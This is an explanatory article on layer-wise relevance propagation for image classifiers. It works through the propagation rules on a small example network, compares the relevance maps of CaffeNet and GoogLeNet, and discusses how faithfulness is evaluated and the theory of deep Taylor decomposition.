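# Layer-wise relevance propagation: relevance maps across network architectures and what coarse and fine maps show

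## Image classifiers, relevance maps and the question of faithfulness

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining single decisions of a neural network. It takes the score an image classifier computed for one class, such as "scooter", and divides it among the pixels of the image. Each pixel's share is its relevance. A relevance map, or heatmap, shows each pixel's relevance at its position in the image, with warm colours for positive values and cold colours for negative ones.

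Sebastian Bach, Alexander Binder, Grégoire Montavon, Frederick Klauschen, Klaus-Robert Müller and Wojciech Samek introduced LRP in 2015. Bach has published as Sebastian Lapuschkin since 2016, and citations of his work vary between the two names. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) cites a paper on evaluating heatmaps with "S. Bach" as a co-author. *Understanding and Comparing Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification* (Lapuschkin, Müller and colleagues, 2017) cites the same paper but gives his name as "S. Lapuschkin".

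The group soon used the maps to compare networks. On an animal photograph, Samek and colleagues found that the map of GoogLeNet, a network from 2014, was sparser and more concentrated on the face than the map of CaffeNet, a close copy of the older AlexNet. They saw the same in many animal images and suggested that GoogLeNet had found a better way to focus on the information that matters. They may be right, but a map can also look finer because of how a network samples the image, regardless of what the network has learned. A visually appealing map can also misrepresent the network.

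### From pixels to a class score

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The basic unit of the network, the neuron, is a small calculation on such numbers:

aⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ)

Here the xᵢ are the neuron's inputs, wᵢⱼ is the weight on the connection from input i to neuron j, and bⱼ is the bias, a constant that shifts the sum up or down. The function max(0, ·), known as the rectified linear unit or ReLU, turns every negative sum into zero. The result aⱼ is the neuron's activation, which becomes an input to neurons in the next layer. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which stay fixed afterwards, so only the activations change from image to image.

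In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes its inputs from a small patch of the grid below, and many neurons share one set of weights, called a filter. In effect, the layer slides the filter across the image and measures how well it matches the patch at each stop. The stride is the number of pixels between stops. An 11×11 filter that moves in strides of 4 across an image 227 pixels wide makes (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 stops per row. A layer with 96 such filters turns the image into 96 grids, or channels, of 55×55 activations. Pooling layers shrink the grids further. Max pooling keeps the largest activation in each small window, and average pooling keeps the mean.

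A neuron's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect it, and it grows with depth. GoogLeNet begins with 7×7 filters at stride 2, followed by max pooling over 3×3 windows, also at stride 2. A neuron after the pooling takes input from three filter positions in each direction, 2 pixels apart, so its receptive field is 7 + 2 + 2 = 11 pixels wide, and its neighbour's field starts 4 pixels further on. CaffeNet has the same field size and spacing in its first layer, which uses 11×11 filters at stride 4, so it lacks the finer stage that GoogLeNet has before pooling.

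The last layer has one neuron per class, whose output is the class score. A final step, the softmax, converts these scores into probabilities. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks*, take the score before the softmax as the quantity to explain. This choice makes sense because the score measures the evidence for the class itself, while a probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

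### AlexNet, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet and won the 2012 ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. The network has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. CaffeNet is the version distributed with Caffe, a software package for training such networks. BAIR, the Berkeley laboratory behind Caffe, describes it as AlexNet "with a minor variation". The Berkeley group's model notes list two differences: CaffeNet pools activations before normalising them instead of after, and it was trained without artificial changes to the lighting in the images. Both networks use 11×11 filters with a stride of 4 in the first convolutional layer.

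*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes GoogLeNet, which won the same challenge in 2014. The network has 22 layers with trainable weights but only a twelfth as many parameters as AlexNet. It starts with ordinary convolutions, followed by nine copies of a building block called the Inception module.

An Inception module processes its input along four parallel paths. Three apply 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters, and the fourth does max pooling. A 1×1 filter combines the channels at a single position. The module then joins the outputs of all the paths into one stack of channels for the next module. In the lowest module the paths contribute 64, 128, 32 and 32 channels, for a total of 256, all on a 28×28 grid. The different filter sizes are meant to capture visual patterns of different sizes, which a single filter size would fit less well. Large filters over many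 channels require a lot of computation, so the module first reduces the number of channels with additional 1×1 filters. After the last module, GoogLeNet averages each channel over its 7×7 grid and needs only one linear layer to produce the class scores, whereas CaffeNet has two fully connected layers of 4,096 neurons each before its output.

The usual measure of a classifier's accuracy is the top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is missing from the network's five highest-scoring classes. Lapuschkin and colleagues put it at 19.6% for CaffeNet and 6.6% for GoogLeNet, a threefold gap, but the two figures are not directly comparable. CaffeNet's is the result of a single network, while GoogLeNet's is the contest result, for which Szegedy and colleagues averaged seven networks over 144 crops of every image. With one network and one crop, GoogLeNet's error was 10.07%. Caffe's own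 retrained GoogLeNet had an error of 11.1% on the centre crop, according to the model notes that Debian distributes with the software. A relevance map explains one network on one crop, so the gap that could matter for the maps is between 19.6% and about 11%. GoogLeNet is still clearly the better classifier, but by less than a factor of two, and any attempt to explain its finer maps by its higher accuracy should take this smaller gap into account.

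### Sensitivity and decomposition

One can ask two different questions about a pixel: whether changing it slightly would change the score, and how much of the current score it accounts for.

Sensitivity analysis measures how strongly the score f responds to a slight change in each pixel value. It computes the slope of f with respect to that value and squares it, (∂f/∂xₚ)². Decomposition methods, including LRP, instead explain the present score by assigning each pixel a relevance Rₚ such that the relevances add up to the score, Σₚ Rₚ = f(x).

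A linear classifier, f(x) = Σₚ wₚxₚ, shows the difference between sensitivity analysis and decomposition. Its slope at pixel p is the weight wₚ, so sensitivity analysis returns wₚ². The natural decomposition returns the terms of the sum, wₚxₚ. If three pixels have weights 2, 3 and −1 and values 4, 0 and 1, the score is 8 + 0 − 1 = 7. Sensitivity analysis gives 4, 9 and 1, ranking the middle pixel highest although it contributes nothing to the score. Decomposition gives 8, 0 and −1, and the minus sign marks the last pixel as evidence against the class, which squaring hides. Worse, wₚ² does not depend on the pixel values, so sensitivity analysis of a linear classifier produces the same map for every image.

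In deep networks the slopes vary with the image, but sensitivity maps and relevance maps still show different things. Samek and colleagues compare the two for a photograph of a scooter. The sensitivity map marks parts of the empty street because adding motorbike-like shapes there would raise the scooter score, so it would be a mistake to read it as an explanation of why the network answered "scooter". The LRP map marks the scooter-like structures that are actually in the photograph. Montavon and colleagues make the same point algebraically. They show that the sensitivity scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, so the scores break down the function's local steepness and don't explain its value.

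Because the relevances in a decomposition sum to the score, a researcher can also add them up over any region, such as the inside or outside of a box around the object, and read the total as that region's share of the score.

It also has a weakness, which is already present in the linear case. Requiring the relevances to add up to the score does not determine how to divide it. Assigning 7/3 to each of the three pixels above would meet the requirement but be useless. Even the natural choice wₚxₚ depends on what counts as zero. GoogLeNet takes pixel values after subtraction of the mean, so zero stands for an average colour rather than black. Moving the zero point and correcting the bias to match changes the products wₚxₚ but not the classifier's scores. Without further criteria, there is therefore no single correct decomposition. A deep network involves more choices, because LRP divides the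 score neuron by neuron from the top layer down, and the user chooses the formula for each division, called the propagation rule.

### Faithful, plausible, coarse

A map is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the network's output depends on, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person. It can have either quality without the other.

Montavon and colleagues describe two classifiers that recognised horses about equally well. For one photograph, the LRP map of a deep network followed the contour of the horse. In the map of the other classifier, an older design known as a Fisher vector model, most of the relevance was on a copyright tag that appeared on many of the horse pictures. Nobody would have drawn this map by hand, but if it was faithful, it revealed a serious flaw that could not be seen from the accuracy figures. A method that highlighted the horse instead would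 have produced a convincing map and left the flaw hidden.

Faithfulness also depends on what the map is meant to show. The marks on the empty street correctly show where changing the pixels would change the scooter score, but they are misleading about how much those pixels contribute to it. People may disagree about whether a map is "right" only because they want it to show different things.

The word "coarse" causes similar trouble, since it covers at least three properties of a map:

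- Large granularity. The smallest detail that the map can show is a block of several pixels. Lapuschkin and colleagues use "granularity" in this sense, and they attribute smoother maps to smaller filters and strides in the bottom layers.
- Relevance spread over a wide area, such as an animal's whole body, where another map concentrates on the face. A map of this sort can still be sharp to the pixel.
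- A map drawn at a high layer and enlarged to the size of the image. GoogLeNet's last Inception module has a 7×7 grid for an image 224 pixels wide, so each cell of such a map would cover a square of 32×32 pixels.

When Samek and colleagues call GoogLeNet's map sparser than CaffeNet's, they are describing its spread. Of the three properties, spread is the most likely to reveal something the network learned, because granularity comes largely from the architecture and the researcher chooses the layer. But spread also depends partly on the method. Montavon and colleagues advise users whose heatmaps are too diffuse to switch to a different propagation rule, which changes the heatmap but not the network.

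### Kinds of evidence

Researchers cannot tell whether a map is faithful by looking at it, so they use several other kinds of evidence, which differ considerably in what they could show. A mathematical proof covers every image and every network that meets its assumptions, but its value depends on which property it proves. For example, a proof can guarantee that relevance adds up to the score, but a useless map that splits the score equally among all pixels also has that property.

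Comparing relevance maps of two networks can reveal a consistent difference and suggest a cause, but the maps alone cannot show how much of that difference comes from what the networks learned and how much from how their layers sample the image.

Editing an image gives more direct evidence of what causes a classifier's score. If a map suggests that the classifier relies on a copyright tag, a researcher can erase the tag, run the classifier again and see whether the score drops. Pixel removal extends this test from one feature to the whole map. The researcher deletes pixels or small patches from most to least relevant and records how fast the score falls. A steep fall suggests that the map ranked the important pixels first. Montavon and colleagues caution that the result depends partly on how the pixels are removed, because a network may behave unreliably on images unlike those it was trained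 on.

Another test replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers and computes the map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the network learned. A change is fairly weak evidence that the map is faithful, since a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent their effect. The most direct check is to construct the images or the network so that the experimenter knows in advance which pixels decide the output, and then compare the map with those pixels. It is hard to extend the results to ordinary photographs, because nobody knows in advance which pixels decide the output there.

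## How LRP passes a score back to the pixels

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defines LRP by two constraints. Each neuron must pass exactly as much relevance as it has to the layer below, and the relevance of each neuron in that layer must equal the sum of what it receives. Any formula that meets both constraints counts as LRP, so the method includes a family of propagation rules.

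### One pass forward, one pass back

The procedure is the same whichever rule the user picks:

1. Run the image through the network and store every activation.
2. Choose a class and set the relevance of its output neuron to the class score. All other output neurons start at zero. The class need not be the network's answer, so one can also ask what in a picture of a dog counts as evidence for "cat".
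3. Divide the relevance of each neuron among its inputs with a propagation rule.
4. For each neuron in the layer below, add up the shares it receives. The patches of a convolutional layer overlap, so one neuron usually collects shares from many neurons above it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the relevance lies on the input numbers.
6. Add the relevances of the red, green and blue values at each position to get one number per pixel.

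Let Rᵢ←ⱼ be the share of relevance that neuron j passes down to its input i. LRP requires that the shares neuron j passes down sum to its own relevance, Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ, and that the relevance of neuron i is the sum of the shares it receives, Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ. Adding up all the shares between two layers gives the same total in either order, so Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ. Because this holds for each pair of adjacent layers from the top down, every layer's relevances sum to the class score, a property called conservation.

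LRP needs no special rule for ReLUs or Inception modules. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), it passes relevance through each ReLU unchanged and divides relevance only at the weighted sums. In an Inception module, it sends each channel's relevance back along the path that produced that channel, then adds the relevance from the four paths at the module's input.

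### The basic rule on a network with two inputs

A network small enough to work by hand shows how much depends on the rule. It has two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, two hidden neurons and no biases:

h₁ = max(0, 3x₁ − 0.5x₂) = max(0, 3 − 1) = 2

h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂) = max(0, −1 + 2) = 1

f = 2h₁ + h₂ = 4 + 1 = 5

The output neuron has relevance 5. Its two inputs, h₁ and h₂, contributed 4 and 1 to the sum, so they get relevance 4 and 1. The rules agree on this step but differ on the next, because each hidden neuron has one input that raised its value and another that lowered it.

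Let zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ be the contribution of input i to neuron j, and let zⱼ be the neuron's whole sum before the ReLU. The basic rule, also known as the z-rule, divides relevance in proportion to the contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

At h₁ the contributions are 3 and −1, which sum to 2. Input x₁ therefore receives 3/2 of the relevance 4, which is 6, and x₂ receives −1/2 of it, which is −2. At h₂ the contributions are −1 and 2, which sum to 1, so x₁ receives −1 and x₂ receives 2. The totals are 6 − 1 = 5 for x₁ and −2 + 2 = 0 for x₂.

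A gradient calculation gives the same numbers. As long as both hidden neurons stay active, f = 2(3x₁ − 0.5x₂) + (−x₁ + x₂) = 5x₁, so the slopes are 5 and 0. Multiplying each slope by its input gives 5 and 0.

If zⱼ includes the bias bⱼ, the inputs together receive the fraction 1 − bⱼ/zⱼ of the neuron's relevance, so relevance is not exactly conserved across the inputs. For example, with contributions of 3 and −1 and a bias of 2, the sum is 4. The inputs get 3/4 and −1/4 of the relevance, and the remaining half stays with the bias. Bach and colleagues suggest spreading this remainder over the inputs if exact conservation matters. Other versions of the rule leave the bias out of the denominator.

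### Rules that tame the division

The basic rule is numerically unstable when the positive and negative contributions to a neuron nearly cancel, because zⱼ is then close to zero and the shares become enormous. With contributions of 3 and −2.99, the shares would be 300 and −299 times the neuron's relevance. They still add up to that relevance, but a neuron that barely fired would dominate the map.

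**The epsilon rule** adds a constant to the denominator:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ))] Rⱼ

The constant ε takes the sign of zⱼ so that it never pushes the denominator towards zero. Each share from the basic rule is multiplied by |zⱼ| / (|zⱼ| + ε), so a neuron loses most of its relevance when its sum is small compared with ε and little when it is large. The lost relevance disappears from the total. With ε = 1 in the lower layer of the example, the inputs get 3.5 and about −0.33, and 1.83 of the original 5 is lost.

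The effect of a given ε depends on how large the sums in the network are, and published values range widely. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* uses 0.001. Bach and colleagues tried 0.01 and 100 on the ImageNet classifier supplied with Caffe, and the smaller value gave finer-looking maps with more negative relevance. Their explanation for this is qualitative, and they checked it on only a few images. The result is still a useful caution when comparing architectures, because changing only a constant in the rule made the same network's maps finer or coarser.

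**The alpha-beta rule** avoids cancellation by handling positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ − β zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻) Rⱼ, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0

Here zᵢⱼ⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, zᵢⱼ⁻ is the same for negative contributions, and zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are their sums. (Bach and colleagues write a plus sign and require α + β = 1, so their β = −1 corresponds to β = 1 in later papers.) The user chooses α and β to set how much negative relevance each neuron creates. With α = 2 and β = 1, a neuron of relevance 4 sends 8 to the inputs that excited it and −4 to those that inhibited it. With α = 1 and β = 0, the inhibiting inputs receive no relevance, and the rule becomes the positive-only rule, which also follows from a Taylor expansion at each neuron.

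In the example with α = 2 and β = 1, x₁ receives 8 from h₁ and −1 from h₂, for a total of 7. Input x₂ receives −4 from h₁ and 2 from h₂, for a total of −2. The positive-only rule sends all of h₁'s relevance to x₁ and all of h₂'s to x₂, so x₁ receives 4 and x₂ receives 1.

If a neuron has no negative contributions, the second term of the formula has nothing to distribute, and the neuron passes on α times its relevance instead of its relevance. This would happen at the output neuron of the example, where α = 2 would give the hidden neurons 8 and 2, which add up to twice the score. The figures above therefore use the basic rule at the output and the alpha-beta rule only below it.

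Montavon and colleagues show how the parameters change the relevance maps of a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits. At α = 1, all relevance was positive and spread fairly evenly along the strokes. At α = 2, negative relevance appeared in places like the broken upper loop of an "8" and made up 5% of the total. At α = 3, it made up 30% and was scattered seemingly at random.

**The gamma rule** is a later compromise, which *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) credits to Montavon and co-authors and still uses. It keeps positive and negative contributions in one fraction but enlarges the positive weights:

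Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ xₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺)] Rⱼ

The sum over k runs over all inputs of neuron j. At γ = 0 this is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches the positive-only rule. According to *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), 0.25 is a common choice. In the example it gives 4.79 and 0.21, a little way from (5, 0) towards (4, 1). The γ term is meant to make the rule more robust. When a neuron's positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the extra weight on the positive ones keeps the denominator away from zero. The simple form assumes that no input is negative, which holds after a ReLU. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) gives a longer version for layers where inputs can be negative.

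**The box rule** is for the pixels themselves. Pixel values differ from activations in that they have a fixed range and, after subtraction of the mean, can be negative. Under the basic rule a pixel with value zero gets no relevance whatever its role in the image. The box rule, as given by Montavon and colleagues, measures each pixel from the ends of its range instead:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [(xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻) / Σₖ (xₖwₖⱼ − lₖwₖⱼ⁺ − hₖwₖⱼ⁻)] Rⱼ

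The lowest and highest values the pixel can take are lᵢ and hᵢ. The numerator is wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − lᵢ) for a positive weight and wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − hᵢ) for a negative weight, so it is never below zero. If the example's inputs can range from 0 to 2, the terms at h₁ are 3 and 0, and those at h₂ are 1 and 2. The inputs receive relevance scores of 4.33 and 0.67. Input x₁ now gets credit at h₂, even though it inhibits that neuron, because it would inhibit it more at its maximum value.

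### Comparison with removing an input

The example is simple enough that we can check these answers against the network's behaviour. Setting x₁ to 0 switches off h₁ and raises h₂ to 2, so f falls from 5 to 2. Setting x₂ to 0 raises h₁ to 3 and switches off h₂, so f rises to 6. By this test, x₁ contributes 3 and x₂ contributes −1. These effects add up to 2 rather than 5 because they leave out what happens when both inputs change together.

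Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging. The method sets all inputs to zero, restores them one at a time, and records how much each one changes the score. The Shapley value of an input is its average change over all possible orders. Here there are two orders. If x₁ comes first, it raises f from 0 to 6, and x₂ then lowers it to 5. If x₂ comes first, it raises f from 0 to 2, and x₁ then adds 3. The averages are (6 + 3)/2 = 4.5 for x₁ and (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5 for x₂.

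| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Epsilon rule, ε = 1 | 3.5 | −0.33 | 3.17 |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 7 | −2 | 5 |
| Positive-only rule (α = 1, β = 0) | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 0.25 | 4.79 | 0.21 | 5 |
| Box rule, range 0 to 2 | 4.33 | 0.67 | 5 |
| Drop in score when the input is set to 0 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

Every method gives x₁ by far the most relevance, but x₂ counts as evidence against the class, evidence for it or no evidence at all, depending on the row. Each result has some justification. A small change to x₂ doesn't affect the score, because its effects through h₁ and h₂ cancel; lowering x₂ from 2 to 1 leaves the score at exactly 5. Below 1, however, h₂ is off, so lowering x₂ further only reduces its inhibition of h₁. Deleting x₂ completely therefore raises the score, which matches the negative sign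 from α = 2 and β = 1, but not its size.

As with the linear classifier, conservation alone does not fix the map. Any pair of numbers that sums to 5 satisfies it, including (0, 5). Bach and colleagues give the example of dividing the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution, which is less obviously wrong than an equal split. For the contributions 8, 0 and −1 of the earlier linear example, this gives about 6.2, 0 and 0.8. The total is right, but the one input that lowered the score now appears as evidence for the class. They suggest a further constraint for neurons whose sum and relevance are both positive. If two inputs push such a neuron up, the one with the larger contribution should get at least as large a share of the relevance. This constraint still leaves the exact values open, and it does not affect how h₁ and h₂ divide their relevance, because each has only one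 input that pushes it up.

Shapley values don't settle which attribution is correct either, because they depend on what "removed" means, and setting an input to zero is only one option. They are also impractical to compute exactly for images because the pixels can be ordered in too many ways, while LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) reports that a larger γ, especially in the lower layers, brings the gamma rule closer to Shapley values in practice. In the two-input network, this holds until γ reaches about 0.88, where the two match exactly. Increasing γ further moves the gamma rule's values away from the Shapley values and towards (4, 1).

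*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that some rules also give relevance to an input that has no effect on the score. Suppose an input excites two identical neurons, and the output adds one and subtracts the other. Changing the input then never changes the score. The positive-only rule still assigns the input positive relevance, because it counts the added neuron and ignores the subtracted one.

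### Pooling and normalisation

Average pooling is a weighted sum with equal weights, so the basic rule applies to it. Max pooling can be handled in two ways. Bach and colleagues treat it as the limit of a family of generalised averages, in which the neuron with the largest activation takes all the relevance because it alone determined the output. Montavon and colleagues propose dividing the relevance in proportion to the activations in the window. If a window holds the activations 5, 3, 2 and 0 and its output has relevance 10, winner-take-all gives 10, 0, 0 and 0, and the proportional rule gives 5, 3, 2 and 0. The proportional rule avoids sudden jumps in relevance when two activations are almost equal, but it also gives relevance to neurons whose values the network discarded.

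Local normalisation layers are harder. CaffeNet uses them to scale each activation down when its neighbours are strong:

yₖ = xₖ / (1 + b Σᵢ xᵢ²)ᶜ

A local renormalization layer does not compute a weighted sum, so none of the rules above applies directly. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) compares two solutions. The simple one ignores the layer and passes all the relevance of yₖ to xₖ. The other approximates the layer's formula by a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curved function with a straight one near a chosen point. The neighbours of xₖ then get shares of the opposite sign, proportional to the squares of their activations, which fits their role of suppressing xₖ.

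A pixel-removal test compared the solutions by replacing pixels with random colours and measuring the area under the curve of the falling score, where a smaller area is better. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel images, the expansion reduced the area from 37.10 to 35.47 with the epsilon rule (ε = 0.01) and from 56.13 to 53.82 with α = 2 and β = 1. On 5,000 ImageNet pictures, it cut the area with the epsilon rule by 26.84 at ε = 0.01 and by 35.84 at ε = 1. With α = 2 and β = 1, the simple solution was better, but only by 0.29. The treatment of the normalisation layers therefore matters less for CaffeNet maps drawn with the alpha-beta rule than for those drawn with the epsilon rule.

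Many newer networks use batch normalisation instead, which after training only multiplies and shifts each channel by fixed amounts. One option in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* is to fold these constants into the weights and bias of the neighbouring layer before applying LRP.

### Different rules at different depths

Early users of LRP applied one rule to the entire network. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes problems with this. Applying the basic rule to every layer of a ReLU network amounts to multiplying each input by its gradient, as in the two-input example. In deep networks the gradient can change erratically between almost identical images, an effect called gradient shattering, which makes the map noisy. The alpha-beta rule produces much cleaner maps, but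 they hardly depend on the class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" highlighted much the same areas, because the rule passes relevance through whichever neurons are strongly active, and those are mostly the same for both classes.

A composite uses each rule where its weakness matters least. Near the output, the epsilon or basic rule preserves the difference between evidence for and against the chosen class. In the convolutional layers, the alpha-beta rule keeps noise from building up. At the pixels, users switch to the box rule or a rule that spreads each neuron's relevance evenly over its inputs. Later composites often use the gamma rule in the middle layers, as in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) and *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*.

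By 2019 this had become common practice because of how the maps looked. To measure the benefit, Kohlbrenner and colleagues calculated the share of a map's positive relevance that falls inside a box drawn around the object. A large object's box contains much of the relevance by chance, so they also multiplied this share by the ratio of image area to box area. A map with equal relevance everywhere then scores 1.

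The test used two networks. One was a CaffeNet trained on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs that often show several kinds of object. It was tested on the 2007 edition, whose roughly 10,000 images gave about 15,000 image-class pairs. The other was VGG-16, a deeper network with small filters, tested on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

| Rules | CaffeNet, adjusted for size | CaffeNet, share in box | VGG-16, adjusted for size | VGG-16, share in box |
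|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, even spreading at the pixels | 2.716 | 0.532 | 1.902 | 0.714 |
| Composite, α = 2 | 2.475 | 0.504 | 1.797 | 0.693 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 2.664 | 0.539 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| Basic rule everywhere | 2.128 | 0.480 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
| α = 2 everywhere | 1.843 | 0.452 | 1.702 | 0.706 |
| α = 1 everywhere | 1.486 | 0.403 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
| Equal relevance everywhere | 1.000 | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 |

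On CaffeNet, the composites clearly outperform the other methods. The VGG-16 results give weaker support to the paper's summary that they do so consistently. The best composite puts 71.4% of positive relevance in the box, against 70.6% for α = 2 everywhere, and the other composites fall slightly below that. The best composite has a larger advantage on small objects, with 39.7% against 33.2% when the box covers at most a quarter of the image.

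The ranking of the single rules also differs between networks. The basic rule beats both alpha-beta settings on CaffeNet and loses to both on VGG-16. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute its poor result on VGG-16 to depth, because shattering gets worse with depth and they count 21 layers in VGG-16 and 13 in CaffeNet. But the data also differ. Most ImageNet pictures show one labelled object, so a map that ignores the class loses little there, while on the crowded VOC pictures it also marks the wrong objects.

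A larger question is whether the measure should reward relevance inside the box. If a network recognises horses by a copyright tag, a map that wrongly highlights the horse does better on this test than a faithful one. The team found that, for both networks, covering the object lowered the score more than covering the background did. That makes the measure reasonable on average, but doesn't show that it is right for any single image. In 2015, Bach and colleagues had decided against judging maps by object outlines, because pixels outside an object can be real evidence. The blank space at the top of a handwritten "4", for instance, helps to distinguish it from a "9". Three of the 2019 paper's six authors had also worked on the 2015 paper.

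The numbers support the claim that composites concentrate relevance on objects and separate classes better than most single rules, but they don't settle which composite to use. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) identifies the main drawback of the modified rules as the need to adjust the parameters, or the mix of rules, to each dataset. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* combined the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers with an epsilon rule at ε = 1, a thousand times the value in the CLEVR-XAI work.

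This freedom to choose a rule is a problem for comparisons between architectures. Montavon and colleagues report that α = 2 and β = 1 work well on CaffeNet, while the positive-only rule is more stable on the much deeper GoogLeNet. If each network's map uses the rule that suits it best, part of the difference between the maps comes from the rules, but a single rule for both may suit one network better than the other.

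## What can be proved about relevance maps

Bach and colleagues chose their first propagation rules largely by trial. Later in 2015, five of the six people behind LRP tried to supply a theory for them in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues), which derived several rules from the Taylor expansion. The algebra is correct, but it proves less about the maps than a reader might expect of a theory.

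### Consistent maps

The paper considers a score f(x) that is never negative. A heatmap method is conservative if the pixel relevances sum to f(x) for every image, positive if no pixel ever gets negative relevance, and consistent if it is both. When the score is zero, a consistent map must be blank, while a conservative one can still contain large positive and negative values that cancel.

Positivity assumes that no pixel can count against the class, as Montavon and colleagues acknowledge. This assumption fails in the two-input network of the previous section, at least by the removal test, since setting x₂ to zero raised the score from 5 to 6. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) found the same effect in a classifier of handwritten digits, whose score rose when they removed pixels with negative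 attributions.

Useless maps can satisfy consistency, just as they can satisfy conservation alone. The 2015 paper mentions one map that spreads the score evenly over all pixels and another that puts the whole score on the first pixel. Montavon and colleagues conclude that nobody can write down every property a meaningful map should have, so the remaining properties have to come from the choice of algorithm. The case for their maps therefore depends much more on whether the derivation is sound than on the consistency theorem.

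### One root point per neuron

A Taylor decomposition starts from a root point x̃, an input for which the score is zero:

f(x) = Σₚ (∂f/∂xₚ at x̃) · (xₚ − x̃ₚ) + higher-order terms

Each term of the sum is the relevance of one pixel. Ideally, the root point is the same picture without the object. The paper illustrates this with a photograph in which a building is blurred but the trees and sky are unchanged, so x − x̃ contains only the building.

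For a deep network, finding the nearest root takes a slow search that may fail, and the higher-order terms leave part of the score undistributed. Deep Taylor decomposition avoids the search by expanding each neuron separately. Suppose the relevance of neuron j equals its activation:

Rⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ)

To find a root, start at the actual inputs and move in some direction v until the weighted sum reaches zero. Input i changes by Rⱼvᵢ / Σₖ vₖwₖⱼ on the way. Multiplying this change by the slope wᵢⱼ gives the share of relevance that input i receives:

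Rᵢ←ⱼ = (vᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ vₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

The direction v is the only free choice, and it determines the propagation rule. In the two-input example, neuron h₂ has weights −1 and 1, inputs 1 and 2, and activation 1. Its activation is zero wherever x₁ = x₂, so any point on that line can serve as its root.

| Rule | Direction vᵢ | Root for h₂ | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w-squared rule | wᵢⱼ | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
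| Basic rule | xᵢ | (0, 0) | −1 | 2 |
| Positive-only rule | xᵢ if the weight is positive, otherwise 0 | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Box rule, range 0 to 2 | xᵢ − lᵢ if the weight is positive, xᵢ − hᵢ if it is negative | (1.33, 1.33) | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The w-squared rule uses the nearest root and divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. It suits inputs that can take any value. But inputs cannot be negative after a ReLU, so the nearest root may lie outside the permitted range.

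The positive-only rule stays inside that range. It leaves the inputs with negative weights as they are and shrinks the others towards zero. If they reach zero, the neuron's sum is Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ⁻ + bⱼ, where wᵢⱼ⁻ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. With xᵢ ≥ 0 and bⱼ ≤ 0, this sum cannot be above zero, so the neuron must have switched off by then and there is a root along the way. Putting this direction into the formula gives

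Rᵢ←ⱼ = (xᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ⁺) Rⱼ

Each share is zero or more, and together they equal Rⱼ, which is the whole proof of consistency.

Montavon and colleagues checked the result on a network with one hidden layer, trained to detect a digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit from 4 to 9. The w-squared and box rules conserved the score, while Taylor decomposition of the entire network lost much of it. The experiment confirms the algebra, but spreading the score evenly over all pixels would also conserve it.

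### Biases and the top-down term

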